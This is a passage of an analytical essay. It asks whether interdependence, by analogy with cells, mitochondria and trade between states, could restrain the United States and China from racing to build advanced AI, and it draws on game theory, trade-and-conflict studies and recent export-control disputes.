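Shared genes don't stay identical, because copying introduces errors. Building a body of 30 trillion cells takes about 30 trillion divisions. If one division in a billion produced a cell that ignored the limits on growth, a person would make 30,000 such cells by adulthood. A check that caught all but one in a thousand would let 30 through. An equally good second check that failed independently of the first would reduce the expected number to 0.03.

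The numbers are invented, but they show why a body needs several layers of policing even when its cells have almost everything in common. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) treats the suppression of cheating as no less necessary to a working body than cooperation. It describes redundant checks on cell division, some of which permanently stop a cell from dividing or kill it when it starts to multiply. Tumour suppressor genes such as *p53* halt the division of damaged cells. Programmed cell death dismantles a cell from within if it is infected, malformed or no longer needed. The immune system kills many of the abnormal cells that remain.

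Much of this machinery sits inside the cell it restrains, so it works without a neighbouring cell having to detect a breach and respond. The nearest equivalent proposed for AI is Aarne and Petrie's guarantee processor, which would sit beside the chip it restrains. The body can also tolerate mistakes, because it can replace most of the cells it kills. States can't police one another by destroying and replacing every suspect.

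Aktipis and Boddy's team divide the cooperation of cells into five forms, which they call the foundations of multicellularity. Cancer cells can cheat on each:

| Form of cooperation | What healthy cells do | How cancer cells cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Most stop dividing unless the tissue needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Die when damaged, infected or surplus | Resist the signals that should kill them |
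| Division of labour | Develop into a specialised type with a particular job | Fail to specialise, and form disorganised masses |
| Sharing of resources | Draw on a common supply and use it efficiently | Stimulate the growth of blood vessels that feed them, and alter their metabolism |
| Care of the surroundings | Help clear waste and maintain the *extracellular matrix*, the protein scaffolding around cells | Break down the scaffolding and invade nearby tissue |

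Cheating here means breaking a shared rule in a way that helps the cheater multiply, and it doesn't imply a plan. A cell may break several rules at once. In some earthworm tumours, dense blood vessels suggest cheating over resources, and the destruction of surrounding tissue suggests cheating over upkeep.

A joint limit on AI most resembles the first form, because each member has to hold back its own growth. Dependence in one area doesn't guarantee cooperation in another. A tumour can escape the body's limits on growth while still drawing on its blood supply, and a state could secretly train a prohibited model while still trading with its rival and honouring most of their other agreements.

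Cancer rates also give some evidence about how much of the body's cooperation comes from policing. Aktipis and colleagues report that more than 9,000 necropsies found cancer in 2.8 per cent of mammals, 2.2 per cent of reptiles and 1.9 per cent of birds. Whales and elephants get less cancer than their number of cells and cell divisions would suggest, a puzzle called *Peto's paradox*. More than 380 necropsies of naked mole rats from laboratory colonies found no malignant tumours, though some animals had growths that might have become malignant.

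The cells of all these mammals depend almost completely on their bodies, so differences in dependence can't easily explain why some species get much less cancer than others. Differences in policing probably explain part of it, though diet, captivity and age at death could also matter. But if interdependence were enough by itself to stop cells from defecting, none of these species would get cancer.

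### Why cancer keeps coming back

Most cancers that kill their host die with it. In the terms of the AI debate, these cancers defect even though defection destroys them.

The reason is that natural selection has no foresight. Suppose one cell begins to divide when it should not, and its descendants double 40 times. They now form a tumour of about a trillion cells, weighing roughly a kilogram, which is often enough to kill a person. At every doubling, the cells that divide faster or survive longer make up a larger share of the tumour. Even if the fortieth doubling kills the person, that has no effect on which cells multiply at the tenth. Unlike a cell, a government could reason backwards from the outcome and decide not to defect.

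The death of one tumour doesn't prevent the next, because each ordinary cancer starts from new mutations in a new body. Deaths from cancer do affect how animals evolve, by favouring those that are better at policing their own cells. This pressure is weak in animals that have finished reproducing, which is one reason cancer is mainly a disease of old age.

A few cancers survive their host's death by spreading to other animals. Dogs pass one tumour to each other during mating, and its cells have outlived their first host by thousands of years. Tasmanian devils spread a facial cancer by biting each other. Aktipis and Boddy's team describe a blood cancer in soft-shell clams that affects up to 95 per cent of some populations, particularly in autumn. They considered the origin of its cells unclear, but in 2015 geneticists studied clams from several places on the North American coast and traced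 the disease to a single line of cancer cells that had spread from clam to clam.

These cells can kill their host without dying themselves. A government could be in a similar position if it expected to survive a catastrophe that destroyed its rival, or if its leaders expected to survive one that destroyed their country. The argument that defection harms the defector then fails, because the defector doesn't share the victim's fate.

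Ordinary cancer is the more troubling example because the cancer cells die with the body they kill. It shows that self-destructive defection can happen under near-total interdependence. States won't necessarily behave this way, since people can recognise a danger before it arrives, and this is probably the best reply to anyone who uses cancer to argue that treaties are hopeless.

But foresight also creates a problem for states that cells don't have. A state may race because it expects a rival to, whereas a healthy cell doesn't turn cancerous in anticipation of its neighbour doing the same. Cancer resembles defection driven by greed without fear, so an argument based on it leaves out the mistrust that drives a trust dilemma.

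Something like selection without foresight may also operate among AI companies. Two companies might start at the same size, with investors and customers rewarding the careless one so that it grows by 100 per cent a year while the careful one grows by 50 per cent. After five years the first would be 32 times its original size and the second about 7.6 times, so the careless company would account for 81 per cent of their combined size. The industry would have become less careful although neither company had changed its behaviour and nobody had wanted this result. Unlike anything in a tumour, though, investors and governments can notice the trend and stop rewarding carelessness.

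### Levin's account of merging players

Levin explains cells' cooperation differently, through the electrical signals they exchange with their neighbours. In Nautilus' *The Biologist Blowing Our Minds*, he argues that a strongly connected cell can't weigh the benefits of leaving: "There is no I; there's we." On this view, the player is the connected tissue rather than a healthy cell that keeps choosing to cooperate.

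*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025), which Levin co-authored, describes cancer as a change in the boundary of this larger self. A cell that loses its electrical connection treats the rest of the body as its external environment. It then pursues the ancient goals of a single cell, feeding and reproducing, at the expense of goals such as maintaining an organ. As the cell becomes more independent, it may loosen its remaining connections further.

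Levin supports this with experiments in which his group gave frogs strong human *oncogenes*, genes that promote cancer, but kept the cells in electrical communication. He says no tumours formed, even though the oncogenes were highly active. If so, a cell's connections can override a strong push toward cancer. It is harder to establish that the connected cells are a single agent. The connections might only carry signals that stop growth, which would be another form of policing. Abramsky and colleagues themselves say that it can be useful to describe a thermostat as intending to keep a room at a steady temperature without believing that it has intentions.

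Levin's other example is *Physarum*, a slime mould that consists of a single cell and can grow very large. When it creeps toward an oat flake, an experimenter can slice off its leading edge, which becomes a separate, smaller slime mould closer to the food. The smaller one could eat the flake alone, or first rejoin the larger mass and share it. Levin reports that it preferred to rejoin. He suggests that a large slime mould is more stable, for instance because it is less likely to dry out.

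The prisoner's dilemma can't describe this choice, because it assumes that the game starts and ends with the same two players. Lakshwin Shreesha, Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin therefore extended the game in *Extending Iterated, Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma to Understand Multicellularity* (2025) so that players on a grid can merge with a neighbour or split apart, as well as cooperate or defect. *Transcendental model selection* describes this as dropping the assumption that the number and boundaries of the players are fixed, and proposes using similar simulations to study how societies develop moral norms.

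*Surveying Michael Levin's Latent Platonic Spaces* (Chaiken, 2025), a set of lecture slides, summarises the simulation's results. When players had a memory of two to four, the grid settled into a single type of cell. Small individuals also tended to surround larger merged ones, like a skin around an organ, although the researchers hadn't programmed this. The simulation rewarded long-run cooperation and selected for fitness, so the cooperation is less surprising than the skin-like arrangement. Because the simulation models tissue, it doesn't provide evidence about governments.

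If two states with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 merged into one player that cared about their combined payoff, that player would choose mutual restraint, because it would get 6, compared with 5 if one half raced and 2 if both did. But if T, the payoff for racing while the other holds back, were 7, the merged player would have one half race, because it would then get 7. Merging removes the conflict between the two halves, but whether the combined state still builds dangerous AI depends on how much it expects to gain.

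Merging also doesn't solve the dilemma if the halves can easily split again. With the original payoffs, a half that broke away and raced while its partner was still holding back would get 5 instead of 3. Cells seem to have lost this option gradually. Libby and Ratcliff, in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, propose that cells acquired traits that each made it harder to return to living alone. Suppose a cell gets 3 in a group and could get 5 alone. If a new trait cuts its solitary payoff to 2, the cell does better by staying, even though its payoff in the group is still 3.

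Trade can work like this for a while, since a country that imports all its chips may lose the skills to make them. But a government can see this happening and pay to reverse it, and is most likely to do so when it fears a rival will exploit its dependence. Abramsky and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the mathematics needed to understand games that add and remove players doesn't yet exist. It would be rash to assume that states are on the same one-way path as cells.

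### Where states differ

The comparison looks weaker when its parts are taken separately:

| | Cells in an animal | States |
|---|---|---|
| Common descent | One egg, with nearly identical genes | Nothing comparable |
| Separate survival | Very rare outside the body | Normal, except perhaps after a global catastrophe |
| Exit | Almost impossible for a healthy cell | Expensive, but a government can plan for it |
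| Policing | Built into each cell and backed by the immune system | No authority above the great powers |
| Foresight | None | Some, which helps a state avoid disaster but also lets it fear a rival's next move |
| Competition among wholes | Bodies that fail to control cheating leave fewer offspring | Only one world |

The most important difference for AI is that states can survive separately. A state usually survives the harm it does to another, and it may come out ahead. A superintelligence that nobody could control might kill people everywhere, and in that respect AI could make the fates of states more like those of cells. But a liver cell also benefits when the heart does well, and a shared danger doesn't give states that kind of stake in each other.

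Foresight is the only trait compared here that gives states a clear advantage over cells. How much it helps depends on whether a government believes the danger is real, can see that its rival believes it too, and can act on that knowledge before its rival does. Interdependence produces neither foresight nor these conditions.

### Partners that are not related

States don't share a common descent as the cells of a body do, but this weakens the analogy only somewhat, because unrelated organisms have also united into more complex ones. Moreno and Ofria, in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, distinguish two kinds of union. In a *fraternal* transition, the partners are kin, like the cells that formed the first animals. In an *egalitarian* transition, they are unrelated. Their example is the origin of mitochondria, the structures that release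 most of the energy our cells get from food.

The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria. More than a billion years ago, some of them began living inside another kind of cell. The two partners had different abilities, and over time neither could reproduce without the other. A mitochondrion is now passed on only if its host reproduces, so it benefits from the host's success even though the two are not close kin.

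States are more like these unrelated bacteria than like sister cells. They have separate origins and different strengths, and one can supply what the other lacks. If the bacteria could develop a common interest, then in principle states could too.

Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, and they use more than a thousand proteins encoded by genes in the cell's nucleus. "Egalitarian" therefore describes the partners' separate ancestry better than their later relationship. A government might suspect that merging with a stronger rival would leave it in the position of the mitochondria.

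The partners still come into conflict. In most plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. Some mitochondrial genes stop a plant from making pollen, which can leave it with more resources for seeds. Suppose a plant passes on one unit of genes through its seeds and one through its pollen, and that losing its pollen raises the amount passed on through seeds to 1.1 units. The mitochondrial genes gain 10 per cent, while the nuclear genes, which use both routes, drop from 2 units to 1.1. Many plants have evolved nuclear genes that switch pollen production back on.

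These two partners can't live apart, and most of the time they work for the same result. They conflict over the one thing that benefits them differently. Similarly, two governments in a joint AI project might both want it to succeed and remain safe, yet fight over military uses that would help only one of them.

The analogy does support a fairly narrow claim, that the parties must depend on each other for the thing they would otherwise compete over. Cells and mitochondria have little incentive to break away because they can't reproduce alone, and reproduction is what they would otherwise compete over. Buying each other's cars and soybeans doesn't make two states dependent in that way. They would have to need each other to build advanced AI. The closest historical precedent may be the pooling of coal and steel in western Europe after the Second World War, when former enemies put the industries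 they had used to arm themselves under a common authority.

Suppose the United States and China developed their most powerful AI only through a joint project, and each held parts of it that the other could not replace. If one state left, both would be in the same position as if both had left. The payoff to the state that left, T, would fall from 5 to 1, and the payoff to the state that stayed, S, would rise from 0 to 1. With R still at 3 and P at 1, greed would be −2 and fear would be 0, so neither state could gain by leaving, whatever the other did.

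States would find it difficult to become this interdependent. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost their independence over many generations and never had to agree to it. Each government would have to knowingly give up its ability to build AI systems alone, and would probably refuse if it suspected the other of keeping a second laboratory in reserve.

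## Whether trade has restrained rival states

Governments may never pool their AI laboratories, but they already depend on one another through trade. If breaking an AI agreement would end that trade, and the trade is worth more than the gain from defecting, the prospect of losing it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Most of the historical evidence on whether rivals have held back for this reason concerns war, which disrupts trade almost at once. An arms race may leave trade untouched, so trade that failed to prevent a war probably wouldn't have prevented an arms race either.

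### Angell and 1914

In *The Great Illusion* (1909), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that war between industrial nations is futile because conquest brings no real gain. A conqueror takes over the government of a territory, but the farms and factories still belong to the people who live there. Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, and in Angell's view the ordinary German was no richer for it. He thought plunder would hurt the conqueror, because modern wealth depends on credit. If a German army emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, the panic would spread to Berlin and ruin German banks and merchants who did business through London. Angell also cited bond prices: investors paid 96 for a Belgian 3 per cent bond and only 82 for a German one, although Germany had by far the stronger army.

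The First World War began five years later, and many people dismissed the book. But Angell had called war futile, not impossible, and a government that wrongly expected to profit could still start one. The war fit his argument fairly well, since Britain and France won but were left with enormous debts. The Second World War is a harder case for him. Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that Nazi Germany extracted a large share of the output of occupied France and other industrial countries. Conquest can be profitable, at least for some years, if the conqueror is ruthless and the local administration keeps working.

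The outbreak of war in 1914 refutes the stronger belief that states with so much trade to lose won't fight. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. They had also spent more than a decade in a naval race, which is a closer parallel to AI than the war is. Their trade grew while they built battleships against each other, so neither country lost exports by building its fleet. The threat of losing trade deters only conduct that would trigger the loss. A state that secretly trained a prohibited AI model would lose no trade until its trading partners found out and decided to stop buying.

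Angell's reasoning also does not apply to the prize in the AI race. He explained why a state might not profit from seizing a neighbour's wealth, but a state that built a decisive AI first would be creating something new.

### What the statistics find

Political scientists have looked beyond single cases by comparing thousands of pairs of countries. They usually count *militarised disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that trade makes such disputes less likely, and extended the result in *Triangulating Peace* (2001). Katherine Barbieri had reported the opposite in 1996. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that open financial markets matter more than trade. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Martin, Mayer and Thoenig separated a country's trade with its rival from its trade with everyone else.

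| Study | Period | Measure of dependence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneal and Russett | 1950–1985, later the 1880s to 1992 | Trade with the partner as a share of national income, for the less dependent state | Lower risk, by roughly two fifths for a pair one standard deviation above the average |
| Barbieri | 1870–1938 | The partner's share of a country's total trade | Higher risk among heavily interdependent pairs |
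| Gartzke | 1950–1992 | Freedom of capital movements, alongside trade | Lower risk with open capital markets; trade adds little |
| Martin and colleagues | 1950–2000 | Trade with the partner and trade with others, separately | Trade with the partner lowers the risk; trade with others raises it |

Part of the disagreement comes from how dependence is measured. Suppose country A's foreign trade equals 10 per cent of its income, and half of that trade is with one partner. Country B's foreign trade equals its whole income, and a tenth of that trade is with one partner. Barbieri measures the partner's share of a country's total trade, which makes A five times as dependent as B, at 50 per cent against 10. Oneal and Russett measure trade with the partner as a share of income, which makes B twice as dependent as A, at 10 per cent against 5.

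The studies also cover different periods. Barbieri's first study runs from the Franco-Prussian War to the eve of the Second World War, while Oneal and Russett's covers the Cold War, when many of the countries that traded most were on the same side. Oneal and Russett controlled for formal alliances, but an alliance treaty is a crude measure of whether two governments have the same enemies. Neighbours also trade more and fight more than distant countries, so a study that ignores distance can make trade appear to cause conflict. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri leaves distance out.

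Gartzke's result suggests that commerce may restrain rivals partly by giving them information about each other's resolve. A government with open capital markets that threatens a rival will frighten its own investors. If it keeps threatening while money leaves the country, the rival has reason to think it is serious and can back down before fighting starts. This could help two states that each wanted an AI limit but doubted the other's resolve to enforce it, though it would not make either state want the limit.

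Martin and colleagues also start from poor information. In their model, two countries in a dispute would both do better to settle, but each knows more than the other about how well it would do in a war and exaggerates this to win concessions. The probability that a dispute ends in war is:

1 − *L*²/(4*V*²*WᵢWⱼ*)

Here *L* is what the two countries would jointly lose by fighting, *V* measures their uncertainty about each other, and *Wᵢ* and *Wⱼ* are what each would have left in a war. If both *W*s are 1 and *V* is 0.1, a joint loss of 0.16 gives a 36 per cent chance of war. If more trade between the two countries raises the loss to 0.18, the chance falls to 19 per cent. Trade with the rest of the world raises the chance of war, because a country with other suppliers and customers loses less by fighting its rival.

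Martin and colleagues test this on 223,788 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Between 1970 and 2000, countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart traded much more with each other and with everyone else. Martin and colleagues estimate that these two increases together raised the yearly risk of conflict between such neighbours from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent, or by about a fifth. If trade between the neighbours had stayed at its 1970 level while their trade with others grew, the risk in 2000 would have been 4.81 per cent. If their trade with others had stayed at its 1970 level while trade between them grew, the risk would have been 3.41 per cent.

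The evidence that outside trade does harm is stronger than the evidence that bilateral trade protects. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the protective effect of bilateral trade disappeared. It returned when they isolated changes in trade that had external causes, such as European tariff cuts for poor countries. They attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate trade figures from countries in conflict, which is plausible but hard to check.

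The effects of trade are extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart. Distance matters in these data because neighbours quarrel over borders and minorities. It might matter much less in a dispute about AI, but if so, fifty years of border disputes are weak evidence about how such a dispute would go.

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply a similar model to the United States and China. They estimate that a conventional war between the two would have cost the United States 14.4 per cent of its consumption in 2014, the peak year. Lost trade accounts for about 1.3 points of this, and most of the rest comes from an assumed 13 per cent fall in output. If breaking an AI limit ended as much trade as a war would, the lost trade would deter a government only if it valued its gain from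 racing at less than about 1.3 per cent of consumption. Bessent's claim that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory implies a far larger gain.

### Expecting to lose the trade

Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, thinks the statistical studies measure the wrong thing, because present trade matters less to governments than the trade they expect. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014), he argues that dependence favours peace when leaders expect trade to continue, and war when they expect to lose it. The same volume of trade can therefore accompany peace or war, which might explain why studies of trade volume disagree.

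The clearest example is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japan's leaders could then either give up their conquests in China or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies before their reserves ran out, and they attacked in December. A country that has built its economy and navy around an import is worse off when the import stops than if it had never bought any.

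The example also shows why the theory is hard to test. The United States imposed the embargo because Japan had already invaded China and moved into Indochina, so Japanese aggression was both a cause and a result of the collapse in trade. Leaders who want a war for other reasons may also justify it by saying that their supplies are in danger.

Trade gives a government little reason for restraint if it expects its rival to cut the trade off anyway. In the earlier matrix, a state gains 2 points by racing against a restrained rival. Suppose its trade with that rival is worth 3 points and would end if it raced. If the trade is sure to continue otherwise, racing doesn't pay. But if the trade has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving even when both states hold back, racing puts only 1.5 expected points at risk, so the state races. The chance of survival must be above two thirds for the trade to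 deter racing.

### Coal, steel and gas

Two European projects tried to use trade to restrain a former enemy. In one, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed in May 1950 to put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries signed a treaty in 1951 that created the High Authority, led by Jean Monnet. It could demand figures from companies, fine them, tax their production and review their investment plans. To rearm, a government would have needed steel from an industry that its neighbours helped to supervise.

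France and Germany have not fought since, but the Coal and Steel Community probably deserves only part of the credit. American troops were stationed in West Germany, Germany had lost half its territory to Soviet control and annexation, and both governments feared the Soviet Union more than each other. The High Authority was also weaker than Schuman's phrase suggests. When it asked for emergency powers during a coal glut in 1959, the member governments refused. The treaty didn't physically prevent either country from taking back control of its own mills, though neither could have done so unnoticed.

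No common authority governed the gas trade between Russia and western Europe. West Germany began buying Soviet gas in the 1970s, partly in the hope that trade would improve relations with Moscow, and the supply continued through the rest of the Cold War. By 2021 Russia provided about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though it also had a great deal to lose, since its pipelines ran west and it could not quickly send the gas elsewhere.

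European countries kept buying Russian gas for months because they needed it to heat homes and run factories. This dependence had made their threat to stop buying less believable. In the earlier calculation, a breach ended trade automatically, but in practice the injured state may find it too expensive to end trade. Russia then stopped much of the flow itself to put pressure on Ukraine's supporters. Its share of the EU's pipeline gas imports fell to about 8 per cent in 2023, and Gazprom, the state gas company, made its first annual loss in more than twenty years. The loss of trade eventually hurt Russia, much as believers in trade had expected, but too late to prevent the invasion.

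The European steel pool and the Russian gas trade differed mainly in who controlled the supply. A French or German government that tampered with the steel industry would have had to deal with the High Authority and five other members, whereas Russia could cut off its gas on its own. Access to AI chips and rare earths today resembles the gas trade far more than the steel pool.

### Control of a hub

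Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to make dependence more mutual over time. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that large networks tend to develop hubs, which are much better connected than everything else. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others by watching what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon* effect, or by cutting a rival off, which they call the *chokepoint* effect.

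Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace money. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. A hub's location gives a state this power only if the state also has domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. They find that the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off from the network.

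Seeing how many chips a rival buys could reassure a state that the rival is keeping to a limit on AI. But if the state can also cut off those chips, the rival has a reason to find a supplier that nobody can watch.

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) gives three conditions for using trade dependence as a weapon. One country or a close alliance must have nearly the whole market, buyers must lack substitutes in the short term, and cutting them off must harm them far more than it harms the seller. China supplied about three quarters of America's medical masks in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so masks did not meet the conditions. American AI chips and Chinese rare earths do meet them. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong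 magnets for cars, missiles and much else.

China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an American government estimate that losing 30 per cent of the supply of neodymium, one of these metals, would cost the United States 2.2 per cent of its GDP, or more than $600 billion. That is larger than the loss Mayer and colleagues attribute to all the trade disrupted by a war. The two models make different assumptions, but the gap suggests that average trade figures can hide a few imports that an economy can't do without. The seller, meanwhile, loses very little revenue by stopping these exports, so its own dependence on the trade barely restrains it.

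### Chips, minerals and models

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the ban as widely seen as retaliation for new chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. That October it added more elements and, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes, claimed authority for the first time over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. The United States had long made similar claims over chips.

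Both governments then pulled back. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and China suspended the newest controls for a year while the two sides paused tariffs. In December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. By May 2026, the US government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters.

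This is probably the best recent evidence that mutual dependence can restrain the two states. Each found that it could hurt the other badly but would be hurt in return, and they made a deal. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, describes the United States as discovering what it is like when others use its own methods against it. But the deal restrained only the use of economic weapons. Neither government promised to build less AI, and the chip sales helped China build more.

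The truce is also fragile. In November 2026, a day before its suspension of the October controls would have lapsed, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* describes this as part of a broader pause while the two sides negotiate a lasting trade deal. China had never lifted its licensing rules of April 2025. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that American officials were complaining that China had not kept its Busan promises. Later that month Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. By Copeland's reasoning, two governments that renew their trade a couple of months at a time should expect little restraint from each other.

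In the same month, the United States closed a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in other countries' data centres, which could supply a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026, according to an estimate in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh). The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100s. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule. The United States put it into effect anyway, in the week Trump and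 Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

Both countries' AI industries also depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Many Taiwanese have called this a "silicon shield", because a Chinese invasion would probably wreck factories that China also needs. American export controls weaken the shield, because the fewer advanced Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if the factories stop. If China fell far enough behind in AI, a war that stopped production could improve its relative position. TSMC's new plants in Arizona also reduce what the United States would lose in such a war, although they still make only a small part of the company's output.

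Dependence runs the other way for AI models. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). China can't use these models as a chokepoint, as it does rare earths, because a company keeps the weights it has downloaded and can switch to an American model at a higher price. Beijing could stop future releases, but that would raise American firms' costs without stopping their work. The models therefore add little to what either country would lose if ties were cut. Singh reports that developers at a leading Chinese laboratory fear an American ban, so even this modest connection may not last.

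### Why rivals reduce their dependence

Each use of a chokepoint encourages others to escape it. Fishman traces China's cross-border payment system, launched in 2015, to the sanctions Washington imposed on Russia the year before. China was not a target but saw that it could become one. The system now has about 1,700 participating institutions. American officials reacted similarly to China's control of rare earths, and in early 2026 Vice President JD Vance gathered ministers from more than 50 countries to find other sources.

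Reducing dependence can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose open trade is worth 3 points to each of two states, and that it costs a state 1 point to develop its own supplies. If only one does so, it can threaten the other without fear of retaliation and extract 2 points from it. The payoffs are:

| | Rival stays dependent | Rival insulates itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay dependent** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
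| **Insulate itself** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by insulating itself, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points instead of 3. If coercion could extract only half a point, neither would insulate itself. The result therefore depends on how much each expects the other to exploit it, and both governments have shown over several years that they will. Anyone who argues that trade removes the incentive to defect from an AI limit has to explain why states wouldn't first reduce their dependence on that trade.

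Mayer and colleagues find that a country has a real incentive to reduce its dependence on a rival, because the country with more to lose from a breakdown has to concede more in negotiations. But in their model, a 25 per cent rise in the cost of getting Chinese goods to the United States lowers the chance of settling a dispute peacefully by about 3 percentage points, from an assumed baseline of 100 per cent. They conclude that the best American tariff on China is 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if the government ignored the risk of war. The exact numbers depend heavily on the baseline, which they chose because nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a good estimate.

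Economies separate more slowly than governments want. A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), reports that China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while total imports kept rising as companies turned to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Of the Japanese multinationals operating in China between 2012 and 2022, 81 per cent took some step to reduce their risk, but only about a fifth cut their ties. Chinese AI companies still want American chips. A former OpenAI researcher whom Singh cites concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had built their latest models on Nvidia processors that the United States bars from sale to China.

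Moving trade from a rival to third countries may be riskier than it looks. Martin and colleagues find that trading less with a rival and trading more with everyone else each raise the risk of conflict. American importers have done roughly this since 2017.

A government that controls a chokepoint must also choose when to use it. To deter China from breaking an AI limit with the threat of losing chips, the United States would have to keep selling them, whereas to slow Chinese AI now, it would have to stop. Fishman reports that within the Trump administration, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted tighter controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted China "addicted" to American chips. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, links Lutnick's idea to the administration's wish to have as much of the world as possible running American models on American hardware.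 The decisions of 2025 and 2026 alternated between the two approaches, which slowed China less than a firm ban would have and gave it ample warning to prepare for one.

### Commerce as a stag hunt

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, take a more hopeful view of the same trade. They argue that a race is a contest for something only one side can enjoy, and that AI models don't fit this description. OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, but anyone who runs one of DeepSeek's open models leaves just as much for everyone else. They therefore call AI a stag hunt, in which the "stag" includes both the profit from developing AI commercially and the avoidance of mistakes.

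Which game two states are playing depends on how they rank the possible outcomes, not on whether the good at stake can be shared. A program that breaks a rival's codes can be copied for free, but its owner would lose by sharing it. A government that wants cheap AI services for its citizens may well prefer to cooperate if its rival does, but one that wants military superiority may not, because only one side can have it.

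Babic and Wong also say that one benefit of selling chips to China is the leverage America gets from the world's dependence on its technology. But that leverage is a large part of what China is trying to escape. Other states would soon stop cooperating with a country that cooperated partly to gain power over them.

Their argument is stronger for the parts of AI where the two countries already do business, such as phones, consumer apps and cheaper models, than at the frontier, where there is much less business to protect. The China Focus essay finds few commercial ties between the leading American and Chinese laboratories, of which it estimates there are perhaps two dozen in total. It presents this as an advantage, because governments can negotiate safety rules with two dozen organisations far more easily than they could redirect tens of thousands of exporters. But a laboratory that broke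 those rules would also have almost no business in the other country to lose.

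## What governments believe about the danger

The leading AI laboratories have little trade to lose by breaking a limit, so fear of AI itself is probably the only thing that could hold the two governments back. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, restraint becomes the better choice once the damage from a catastrophe passes certain thresholds, and both states know how great that damage would be. Real governments have to guess both the damage and how far AI can advance before a catastrophe becomes likely. Laboratory experiments, most designed with climate change in mind, show how each kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

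### Losing everything with a known probability

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the members kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it held less, they lost that money with a probability of 90 per cent in ten groups, 50 per cent in another ten and 10 per cent in the last ten. The students knew their group's probability from the start.

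A fair share of the target was €20, which makes it easy to work out what each group stood to gain:

| Chance of losing the money | Each keeps, if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average, if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

It was reasonable for the groups facing a 10 per cent risk to miss the target, because meeting it would have left them poorer on average. Oye calls this situation deadlock. At 90 per cent the game was a trust dilemma. A student did best to pay the last €20 if they expected the other five to pay €100 between them, but to keep the money if they expected the others to pay nothing. Half of the groups facing this higher risk missed the target, even though meeting it would have left each member with five times as much, on average, as if nobody had paid.

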